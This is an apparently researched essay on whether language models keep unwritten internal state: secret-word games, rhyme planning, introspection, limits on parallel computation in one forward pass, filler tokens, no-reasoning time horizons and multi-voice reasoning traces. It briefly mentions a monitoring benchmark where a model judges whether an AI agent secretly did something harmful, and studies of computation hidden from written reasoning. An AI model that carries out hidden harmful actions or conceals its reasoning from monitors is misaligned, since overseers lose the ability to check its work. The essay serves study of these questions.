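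The third test was a number trick in which the model had to choose four numbers, repeat them in the same order, and then carry out a series of moves and removals. The model set one number aside along the way, and if it followed the steps correctly, the last number left would match it. Without a chain of thought, the models gave two matching numbers in 0% to 26% of 150 attempts. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every attempt, o3-mini in 97%, and o4-mini in only 36%.

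Even when a model passes, it may not have kept a secret. It can choose four numbers when the final question arrives, work through all the steps in its chain of thought, and report the result. The numbers are then stored in the written text, and the model chose them after several turns in which it was supposed to be using them already. A model can also pass by answering "7" twice.

### Hangman with and without private notes

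A newer study, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), tests directly whether a model sticks to one secret. Models chose a secret word and answered a player's guesses. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into separate copies. In one, they asked for the word. In each of the others, they asked whether it was a particular word, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted all the clues. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, denied the rest, and hadn't given the word away earlier. A second game worked the same way, with the model playing a patient with a hidden illness.

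The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed under three conditions. In the first, the model had only the visible conversation. In the second, the software also kept all the model's earlier hidden reasoning. In the third, the model updated a short private note after every turn.

| Model | Hangman: visible text | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private note | Illness: visible text | Illness: reasoning kept | Illness: private note |
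|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Random guessing would get all five yes-or-no questions right about 3% of the time, so the Hangman scores with visible text alone are not far above chance. Qwen3 32B scored low in the illness game at least partly because it often named the illness in its visible replies. The note was usually shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

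Hidden reasoning and private notes are text in the context window, even though the player can't see them, so the large improvement comes from written state. Chat software usually deletes the reasoning after each turn, along with the word. Baldelli and colleagues document failures in the chat products of late 2025, which ran on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer products may do better simply because their software keeps the reasoning.

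The paper also presents a proof that no model can play properly from the visible text alone. Suppose the clues so far fit both "jazz" and "lamp", and the player guesses Z. The right reply is yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "lamp". But a model that has only the visible text is equally likely to say yes in either case, so it can't be right in both.

This proof doesn't fully support its conclusion, because it assumes that the secret can vary while the text stays the same, as it can when a human chooses the word. A model could choose "jazz" every time it receives the same opening and answer every guess accordingly. The person guessing would still be unable to tell "jazz" from "lamp", and the replies would be consistent. The text must determine any unwritten secret in a transformer in this way, because chance enters only when the software samples a token, and that token becomes part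 of the text. The architecture thus allows a model to keep a secret word in its cache, but the poor scores show that these trained models don't do so reliably.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Models sometimes prepare words before writing them. Anthropic's Claude continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic explains that the second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense of why he grabbed the carrot. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the model was already considering rhyming words at the line break.

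At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

This is much better evidence of unwritten state than a guessing game can provide. The researchers found the planned word inside the network, and changing it changed the later text. In the carrot couplet, the plan lasted for the six words between the line break and "rabbit". However, the two candidates were alternatives for the same place in the text, so the experiment shows a model choosing between two endings rather than running two characters.

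Training may explain why a model represents a planned rhyme in advance but not a secret number. The first line of a couplet makes certain endings likely, so a model predicts the second line better if it prepares them early. When someone in a text thinks of a number without revealing it, the text doesn't determine which one. The best prediction is spread over the numbers people tend to choose, and settling on one in advance wouldn't improve it.

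### Thinking of one topic while writing about another

Anthropic has also tested whether a model can keep one topic in its activations while writing about another. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared the activations of several Claude models with patterns for known concepts. In one experiment, described by The Decoder, the model had to write a sentence while thinking about aquariums. The models could change how strongly they represented a concept when the prompt told them to think about it, even while copying an unrelated sentence.

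So a second topic can be active while the model writes about something else, for at least a sentence. But the prompt contained the word "aquariums", which attention could fetch again at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the topic would have lasted without that reminder. It also doesn't show that the model used the topic for anything, since the sentence was supposed to come out the same with or without it. A background role active in this way may not influence the scene at all.

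Another of Lindsey's experiments does show an effect on later text. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Usually the model apologised and called the word a mistake. If they had first added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier activations, the model answered that the word was intentional and gave reasons.

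The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the different answer must have come from internal state that wasn't in the text and lasted from before the reply until the next question. That is longer than a line of verse, but the researchers had planted the state. The models were also highly unreliable at reporting on their own activations, even Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which generally did best.

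Tobias's suspicion of Mara after her remark about developers is more like the rhyme than the secret number, because the text makes it likely. His next line might be the same whether or not the model stored the suspicion in its activations at the remark. To find out, researchers would have to remove the suspicion from those activations and check whether his line changed. None of these experiments tested a character this way.

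The thief in the case of the missing letter is more like the secret number. If the text so far fits either Mara or Ines as the thief, the model may pick one only when it writes the confession, unless the writer has already named the thief in a private note.

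## Whether one forward pass can do two multi-step computations

A model can keep facts about several characters separate in its activations, but to answer the question about a majority vote on the house in one word, it must also work out every sibling's vote at the same time. Suppose each vote takes three steps: calculate the sibling's share, compare it with what they need, and adjust the result for their secret. Each step depends on the one before, and a final step counts the votes.

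If a model with 80 layers needs 10 layers per step, it can do at most 8 steps in a row in one forward pass. That is enough to work out the three siblings' votes at the same time, which takes 3 + 1 = 4 steps, but not one after another, which takes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10.

### Width and depth

The width of a computation is the number of operations that run side by side, and its depth is the number that must run one after another. A transformer is wide because every layer works on every position with many attention heads and a large feed-forward network. The number of layers limits its depth.

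The discussion of *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a post on an AI forum, compares two tasks. If a prompt lists Paris, Washington, London and other capitals and then asks which country the second one is in, the model has probably already looked up every country while processing the list. It would do much worse if it had to list the capitals internally, ordered by the size of their countries, and name the 23rd. That task also has few dependent steps, but the model can't do the lookups in advance.

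Width can sometimes replace depth. Suppose a function f maps each number from 1 to 30 to another number in that range, and the model has to apply it six times. Applying f once per round takes six rounds. A wide network could instead spend one round building a table of f(f(x)) for all 30 numbers in parallel, then apply that table three times, which takes four rounds in total.

The distinction suggests a test for parallel computation. Researchers can measure the largest number of dependent steps a model can manage on one problem, then the largest total it can manage on two independent problems of the same kind. If it manages 6 steps on one problem and 5 on each of two, it must have done some of those 10 steps in parallel. If it manages only 3 on each, the two problems are probably competing for the same layers. The prompt has to require a single answer that depends on both problems, such as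 the sum of their results, so that the model can't write down one result before computing the other.

### The test on GPT-3.5

Two researchers ran this test on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned the model on examples of each task and told it to answer with one number and no written steps.

Their first problem used permutations, which are functions that shuffle a set of numbers. The prompt listed a permutation f of the numbers 1 to 30 and asked for a result such as f(f(3)). The researchers trained the model on 900 examples, 100 for each number of steps from 2 to 10. It learned to apply a permutation up to six times, though its accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps grew. From seven steps on, it did no better than guessing.

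In the double version, the prompt listed two permutations and asked for a sum such as f(f(x)) + g(g(y)). The model did so badly that the researchers made the task easier by using permutations of only six numbers and adding examples with fewer steps for one or both functions. After another 900 examples, the model was right nearly every time with one step of each function. Several further attempts to train it to do two steps of each failed, even though it could do six steps in a row on a single problem.

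In the second problem, a character alternately added to and multiplied a pile of rocks. The model learned to do five operations on one pile. When the problem had two characters and asked for their combined rocks, the model learned to do three operations on one pile and one on the other, but its accuracy was poor with three on one and two on the other. Even success at that last version would have been weak evidence of parallel computation, because splitting five operations between two piles produces smaller numbers, which are easier to calculate with.

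The third problem used sequences in which each number depends on the two before it. The model usually failed to learn to add even the third terms of two such sequences, which takes one step in each sequence and then an addition.

By contrast, the model easily learned to add up about 50 numbers, and the researchers found no sign of a limit. This task needs width but little depth, because a network can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing 50 numbers in six rounds.

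### Was the training too weak?

Readers objected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might not have been able to teach the model this skill. OpenAI hadn't published how the service worked. Its price didn't depend on storing a full copy of each customer's model, so the service may have trained only a small add-on. These readers thought such add-ons teach facts well but new abilities poorly.

One critic suggested replacing fine-tuning with many examples in the prompt. If that worked better, the fine-tuning was at fault. The researchers had already tried 50 examples. The model got about 60% right with two steps of one permutation, and it failed even with one step of each of two permutations. Fine-tuning had therefore helped considerably, although stronger training might have helped more.

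The detailed results strengthen the objection. The fine-tuned model did better than chance with no steps of f and two of g, but not with two steps of f and none of g. These tasks are equally deep, so a shortage of layers doesn't explain the difference. The failure with two steps of each may therefore be due as much to the training as to the network. The researchers called their results preliminary and limited their conclusion to GPT-3.5 with light fine-tuning.

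### Networks trained on mixed inputs

Critics also pointed to an earlier result that involved much heavier training. In *DataMUX* (2022), Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues trained transformers to process up to 40 texts as a single input. Each text first goes through its own fixed linear transformation, which marks its place in the combined input. The software combines the transformed texts into one input of ordinary size, which the network processes once. A final layer separates the output into one vector per text and makes a prediction from each.

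When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the network lost less than 2 points of accuracy with 20 texts and less than 4 with 40. With 40 texts, it processed up to 18 times as many per second as an ordinary transformer. Murahari and colleagues also constructed, on paper, an attention network that processes N inputs in N independent subspaces.

Later papers extended the idea. *MIMONets* (2023) binds each input to its own key, a long vector that moves the input into a subspace at right angles to the others, and limits interference between inputs in later layers. *RevMUX* (2024) is designed to mix inputs for an already trained language model without changing its weights.

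In soft thinking, by contrast, an ordinary model receives the average of two words' embeddings and soon drops one of the words. The networks in *DataMUX* keep 40 texts apart because each text has its own transformation and training penalises every wrong prediction. Ordinary language models are not trained to separate combined texts.

*DataMUX* shows that a transformer can process several inputs in one pass. It doesn't show that a transformer can run several long calculations at once, because judging a sentence may take only a few dependent steps. Both this result and the GPT-3.5 test are dated. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the *DataMUX* networks labelled texts rather than holding conversations.

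### Chains of facts in newer models

Newer studies have mostly measured only how many dependent steps a model can do on one problem. They often use multi-hop questions, in which each fact leads to the next. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a two-hop example, finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude first activated features for Texas and then connected them to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it had taken two steps without writing down the first.

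Whether a model can combine two facts without written reasoning depends on how it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both facts, but without written reasoning, they did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born. They could combine two invented facts when these appeared together in a prompt or training document. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

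The order of the layers might explain some of these failures. If the network looks up marriages in layer 20 and birthplaces in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up where she was born. But randomly placed facts should be in the right order about half the time, so this can't explain scores at chance level. Balesni and colleagues also trained a model to store the first fact in lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still failed.

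In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in open models and tested how well they combined facts, either given in the prompt or recalled from memory. They reported detailed results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. When the prompt contained the facts, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models combined two facts correctly every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. Kimi was right 81% of the time with four facts, but only 29% with six. When the models had to recall the facts, they were right 37% to 64% of the time with two facts and at most 12% with four or more, although they knew every fact.

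One likely reason is that attention can fetch a fact from the prompt in many layers, while a fact stored in the weights may be available in only some. The model would therefore have an advantage in a story whose prompt states each sibling's secret.

The same models had much more trouble with branching paths. Detkov and colleagues described a random network of 50 to 60 points, with about three connections per point, and asked for a point exactly two connections from a given start. The models could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. About one point in seven is at that distance, so random guessing would be right 14% of the time. This task takes two steps, like following two links in a chain, but the model also has to compare its answer with the start's direct neighbours to rule them out.

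Other studies also found that models could do few steps without writing them out. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The transformers answered about 50% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of this advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while R1, its version trained to reason in writing, carried out more than 100.

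### More positions for the same number of layers

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute on, but no more layers. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares adding filler tokens to making each layer wider, and writing out a chain of thought to adding layers. The post describes an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which a transformer with six attention heads had to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A list of 14 numbers contains 364 possible sets of three. The model learned to spread the checks over the filler positions and then pick out the right set, but it needed training specifically for this task.

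Filler didn't help commercial models in a 2023 study, but it does help several newer ones. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplications of two four-digit numbers and on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. The filler for every problem was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

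| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

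The researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves into the replies of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so the results for these two models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 solved almost every problem without filler, which suggests that chains of five to seven operations are no longer a good test of the best models.

More width helps even with nested arithmetic, in which each operation needs the result of the last, because extra positions can let each step use fewer layers. In the 80-layer model, a step that takes 10 layers might take only 8 if the model can spread the work over more positions, which would make room for 10 steps instead of 8.

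Some of the gain from filler may not come from computation on the problem. In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, and filler still helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points for smaller open models on multiple-choice questions, but the best kind of filler varied by model, and more than 64 padding tokens severely hurt most of them.

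### Two facts at separate positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for the intermediate results at the filler positions. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. In one of their own tasks, the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

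The researchers placed a row of dots between the question and the answer and applied the logit lens at each dot. In DeepSeek V3, the first number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there, but the sum was missing.

To test whether the model used these numbers, Brauer and colleagues copied cache entries between prompts that shared one fact and differed in the other. They measured how far the other prompt's answer rose in the model's ranking of possible tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to detect produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region. Copying the other 41 positions did little. For the second number, copying 16 positions produced 85% of the effect.

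This is good evidence that a model can hold two intermediate results at different positions and use both for one answer. The dots were already in the prompt, so the model could process all of them in one forward pass. But each intermediate result came from a single lookup, so the experiment doesn't show two multi-step computations.

DeepSeek V3's accuracy also suggests that handling two facts together is harder than handling each separately. Without filler, the model solved 54% of the sums with one fact and one given number, but only 21% of the sums with two facts. If it had an independent 54% chance with each fact, it would have solved 29% of the two-fact sums. Filler raised its accuracy to about 72% with one fact but only to about 24% with two, whereas independent chances of 72% would have given 52%.

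This comes close to the one-against-two test, but the two tasks used different kinds of facts, and the researchers ran the two-fact task on a compressed version of the model. The low score could be due to harder facts, compression or trouble combining the numbers. In the wrong answers, both numbers were present but their sum was not, which suggests that combining them was at least part of the problem. We might expect this if attention has limited bandwidth.

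### Three minutes without written reasoning

A broader measure is how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about three minutes.

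The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Horizons for software tasks with written reasoning have doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues think this is because most progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning rather than more reasoning within a pass.

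These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed many of the human times, and using only measured times gives a similar doubling time but a confidence interval of 166 to 1,883 days. For the newest models, the horizon could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 seconds to an hour.

The time a task takes a person also depends on both its width and its depth. A person might spend three minutes on 20 easy comparisons or on one difficult chain of steps, but a transformer can do the comparisons in parallel.

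Reading tasks show the difference most clearly. In the main analysis, only one benchmark had tasks that take people more than half an hour. In it, the model acts as a monitor, reading a record of an AI agent's work and judging whether the agent secretly did something harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on these tasks than on many five-minute ones. A person has to read the record line by line, but the model can check many passages in parallel, and one suspicious action may be enough to settle the question. A time horizon of an hour on such tasks therefore doesn't imply that the model can do an hour's worth of dependent reasoning.

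These long tasks came from one benchmark with its own scoring method, so they are weak evidence about long tasks in general. But they had little effect on the overall trend. When Ward and colleagues left out each benchmark in turn, their conclusions stayed much the same.

### Parallel paths in addition

The most detailed example of parallel computation within a chatbot comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Anthropic, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together, they gave 95.

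The interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar method in which a model represents numbers as positions on several circles. A number's position on a circle of length 5 shows its remainder after division by 5. For 6 + 8, the model adds the remainders 1 and 3 on this circle and gets 4. On a circle of length 10, it adds 6 and 8 and also gets 4, since 14 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 10. The model adds on all the circles in parallel, and the combined results represent 14.

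These parallel paths all start from the same two numbers and contribute to the same answer, and the model doesn't need any path's state afterwards. They therefore aren't separate processes in the way a cast of characters would require. The computations of Mara's and Tobias's votes would be separate if each had its own inputs and steps, and if changing Mara's secret changed her vote but not his.

The two-fact sums come closer to this. Brauer and colleagues could replace one number while keeping the other fixed, so the model's two lookups were at least partly independent.

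### The comparison nobody has made on current models

No one appears to have published a version of the GPT-3.5 test on a current model, with one and then two chains of the same kind and no written reasoning. The closest test is in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), in which models counted identical items while doing a second task, such as following a chain of pointers or applying a rule to a grid. For each model, only one kind of second task lowered the count. The paper concludes that this doesn't establish a shared capacity, because the tasks might interfere in some other way.

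*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a silent task to a prompt, such as multiplying 34 by 26 or counting how often "the" appears. The model reports the result of the task in a separate field of its reply. It could do the multiplication when it reaches that field, so a correct reply doesn't require two computations in one pass.

Tests with written answers have the same problem. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models did worse on knowledge questions when they also had to follow a formatting instruction. The reasoning model o4-mini solved 93% of single mathematics problems without the instruction, but only 27% of sets of three with it. Without interference, it should have solved about 80% of the sets, if success on each problem was independent of the others. The instruction may explain much of the further drop to 27%, but the comparison changes both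 the number of problems and the format.

A better test would use one kind of problem, such as applying a permutation repeatedly. It would measure accuracy for every number of steps on one permutation, then for every combination of step counts on two. The starting values would come at the end of the prompt so that the model couldn't work out the results earlier. The answer would be a single token that depends on both results. A control prompt would include the second permutation without requiring the model to use it, because the longer text alone might lower accuracy.

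Researchers should run this test on an open model and train all its weights on both versions, since the GPT-3.5 result left open whether the training was too weak. They could then look for the intermediate results of both chains in the same layers and change one result to see whether the other stays the same. They could also repeat the test with filler tokens to learn whether a model that fails with two chains lacks the width to run them in parallel.

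## Whether the voices in a reasoning trace are separate processes

A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can do two calculations in turn, so it doesn't have to fit both into one forward pass. The resulting text, called a reasoning trace, often reads like a conversation. In an invented trace about the siblings' inheritance, the model writes that each of them gets 40,000, then "Wait, Tobias already borrowed 6,000", and then "But was that a loan or a gift?" A reader could take these lines for a conversation between a calculator, a critic and a lawyer, or for one person thinking aloud.

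Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that internal conversations help explain why reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary ones. They define a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives". This defines a kind of text, which a single process could produce. They explicitly take no side on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of one.

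Two of them go further in a later essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which states that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage on hard problems. Even so, the essay describes the output of today's models as a single conversation and calls for new systems that run several streams of deliberation in parallel.

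### How a judge counts voices

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Two of the six, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write a long trace before they answer. The other four are ordinary chat models, including some closely related to these two. A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in every trace.

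The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the reasoning models' traces contained each behaviour at least twice. The comparison uses answers to the same problem and adjusts for trace length.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| A question that the text goes on to answer | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| A change of viewpoint or approach | 21.3 | 37.8 |
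| A conflict between viewpoints | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| A reconciliation of viewpoints | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The differences are large, except that DeepSeek-R1 didn't have significantly more conflicts than DeepSeek-V3, which fits poorly with a theory that treats debate as central.

The judge also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each, and assigned every stretch of text to one of them. It found five perspectives, including a planner and a sceptical verifier, in DeepSeek-R1's trace for a chemistry problem. For the task of rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven in DeepSeek-R1's trace and one in DeepSeek-V3's.

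To check the judge, Kim and colleagues used 1,196 transcripts of human debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and merged each debate into one block of text. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, where 1 is perfect. It attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four.

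So the judge can tell people apart when several people really spoke. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this check can't show how often the judge splits one speaker into several. Its instructions make such splitting likely, because they list words such as "wait", "but" and "actually" as possible signs of a new perspective, along with corrections and moves from calculating to checking. The judge can therefore count a person who corrects their own slip as two people. It may find more perspectives in reasoning models largely because these models check and correct themselves more often.

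The personality scores have a similar weakness. For a given number of perspectives, those in DeepSeek-R1's traces differed more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in DeepSeek-V3's. But one item on the questionnaire is whether the person tends to find fault with others, so a passage by any writer that points out an error will score low on agreeableness.

In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the same kind of text as a monologue rather than a society. They use QwQ-32B as their example and treat the model's repeated "Wait..." as a sign of wandering attention.

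### Steering towards surprise

Kim and colleagues' best evidence comes from steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into 32,768 simpler features, and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". About 66% of the passages that activated this feature were conversations.

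The test was the Countdown game, in which the model must reach a target number by applying basic arithmetic to given numbers. Adding the surprise feature at every token raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature added, all four conversational behaviours became more frequent, and the model checked its result against the target almost six more times per trace.

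In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a single paragraph and gave a formula containing numbers it wasn't allowed to use. With steering, it tried one combination after another, often writing "Wait" and "Another idea", until it reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). It then checked the sum and confirmed that it had used each number once.

The steered trace is many times longer, and this alone could explain much of the gain. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle has a 10% chance of success, and the model recognises a correct solution when it finds one. Three attempts then solve 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the puzzles, and eight attempts solve 57.0%. More attempts and a reliable check can therefore raise accuracy without a second voice. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared the behaviours, but not when they reported the two accuracy figures.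 A fairer comparison would let the unsteered model write as much text as the steered one.

They also compared the surprise feature with 300 conversational and 300 non-conversational features, picked at random and each tested on 16 puzzles. The conversational features improved accuracy by about 4 points more than the non-conversational ones, and the surprise feature did far better than either group. So not just any push to the activations would have worked as well. The results also suggest that a conversational tone adds little by itself and that most of the gain comes from something particular to surprise. The comparison may understate the effect of conversation, though, because the conversational group could include any feature with an above-average share of conversational passages, while the surprise feature was in the top 1%.

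Steering also activated a wider range of features that another model had labelled as related to personality or expertise, even after an adjustment for length. Kim and colleagues regard this as internal evidence of diverse perspectives. But the labels are broad. Almost half of all the features are labelled as related to expertise, and one of the personality features that became more active represents informal expressions of confusion or frustration. A trace full of "Hmm" and "Wait" would activate that feature whether or not the model was simulating several characters.

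Evans and colleagues' claim that conversation accounts for the advantage is also stronger than the original estimate supports. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the reasoning models were 26 points more accurate than the ordinary ones. They attributed only about 8 of these points to the conversational behaviours and emotional roles, such as agreeing or showing tension, that the judge had counted. That estimate rests on correlations between what a trace contains and whether its answer is right.

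### Rewarding only the right answer

Kim and colleagues then asked whether conversation appears without anyone training for it. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and the right format 10%, with nothing for dialogue. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Conflicts between viewpoints and question-and-answer exchanges became more frequent throughout, while changes of viewpoint increased until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation hardly increased.

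At step 120, the judge found two personas in a sample trace. It assigned the attempted sums to a methodical calculator, and remarks such as "Again, no luck" to an evaluator. Kim and colleagues add that the two recognise themselves as a group, because the text uses "we". But a mathematician working alone also writes "we", and anyone might say "no luck" after a failed attempt. The lack of reconciliation also fits a plain search, which discards failed attempts rather than reconciling them.

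A further experiment tested whether dialogue helps a model learn. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 500 correct solutions written as conversations between two, three or four characters, and another copy on correct solutions to the same problems written as monologues. At step 40 of reinforcement learning, the copy trained on conversations solved about 38% of the puzzles and the copy trained on monologues about 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores at step 150 were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model that skipped this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on conversations.

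The two sets of solutions differ in more than the number of speakers. In the sample conversation, the characters have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. They try 5 × 4, notice that 20 is too low, and recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it once. The copy trained on the conversations may therefore have learned more about recovering from failed attempts, which is useful in Countdown. For the Llama version, the researchers merged all the speakers' reasoning into a single block, so the benefit didn't depend on giving each speaker a separate block. Training on monologues with the same failed attempts would show whether the characters contribute anything.

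### Persona vectors as measuring tools

A judge that reads only the text can't detect whether the network has a separate state for each voice. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked at the activations instead. They used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with a trait or role. To find the vector for a planner, they instructed the model to respond like a strategic planner, then instructed it not to plan, and subtracted the average activations:

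planner vector = average with the planner instruction − average with the opposite instruction

At each token of a trace, they then measured how far the activation pointed in that direction. If v is the vector and a the activation, the score is

score = (v · a) / length of v

Herrmann and colleagues did this for eight personas based on a theory of how people solve mathematical problems: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor, and arbiter, which commits to a final answer. They call the eight scores over time a polylogue but state that the word doesn't imply separate agents or voices.

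The scores followed a common pattern in all four models. The interpreter dominated at the start of a trace and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and solver active in between. Labels based on the text alone show a similar order. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), planning fell from 33% of steps in the early part of the traces to 6% in the late part, while concluding rose from 0% to 30%. Backtracking was more common in the middle and late parts than at the start.

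This looks more like a single task moving through its phases than like a debate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a committee can also have one member who introduces the problem and another who announces the decision.

### What the eight directions measure

Herrmann and colleagues tested the persona vectors in several ways. The table gives three of the results for each model, with accuracy in percent.

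| Model | Effective rank (maximum 8) | Match with text: persona scores | Match with text: frequency baseline | Accuracy before steering | Accuracy after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4 | 48.8 |

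The effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions among the eight vectors. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation along each independent direction, it is

effective rank = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If eight directions share the variation equally, the result is 8. If one direction has 80% of the variation and a second has the remaining 20%, the result is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. The measured values of 1.85 to 3.74 mean that the eight personas overlap heavily and are equivalent to about two to four separate measurements. By contrast, in the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five independent processes, the sets of directions for each process hardly overlapped.

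Some of the overlap may come from the method, because Herrmann and colleagues used the same prompt template for every persona. But other work also finds substantial overlap between personas. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors aren't at right angles to each other and that they shift together during further training. It also describes research on three open models in which roles differed mainly in their positions along a few directions. The paper suggests that personas largely use the same circuits, and that the vectors only adjust how these circuits operate.

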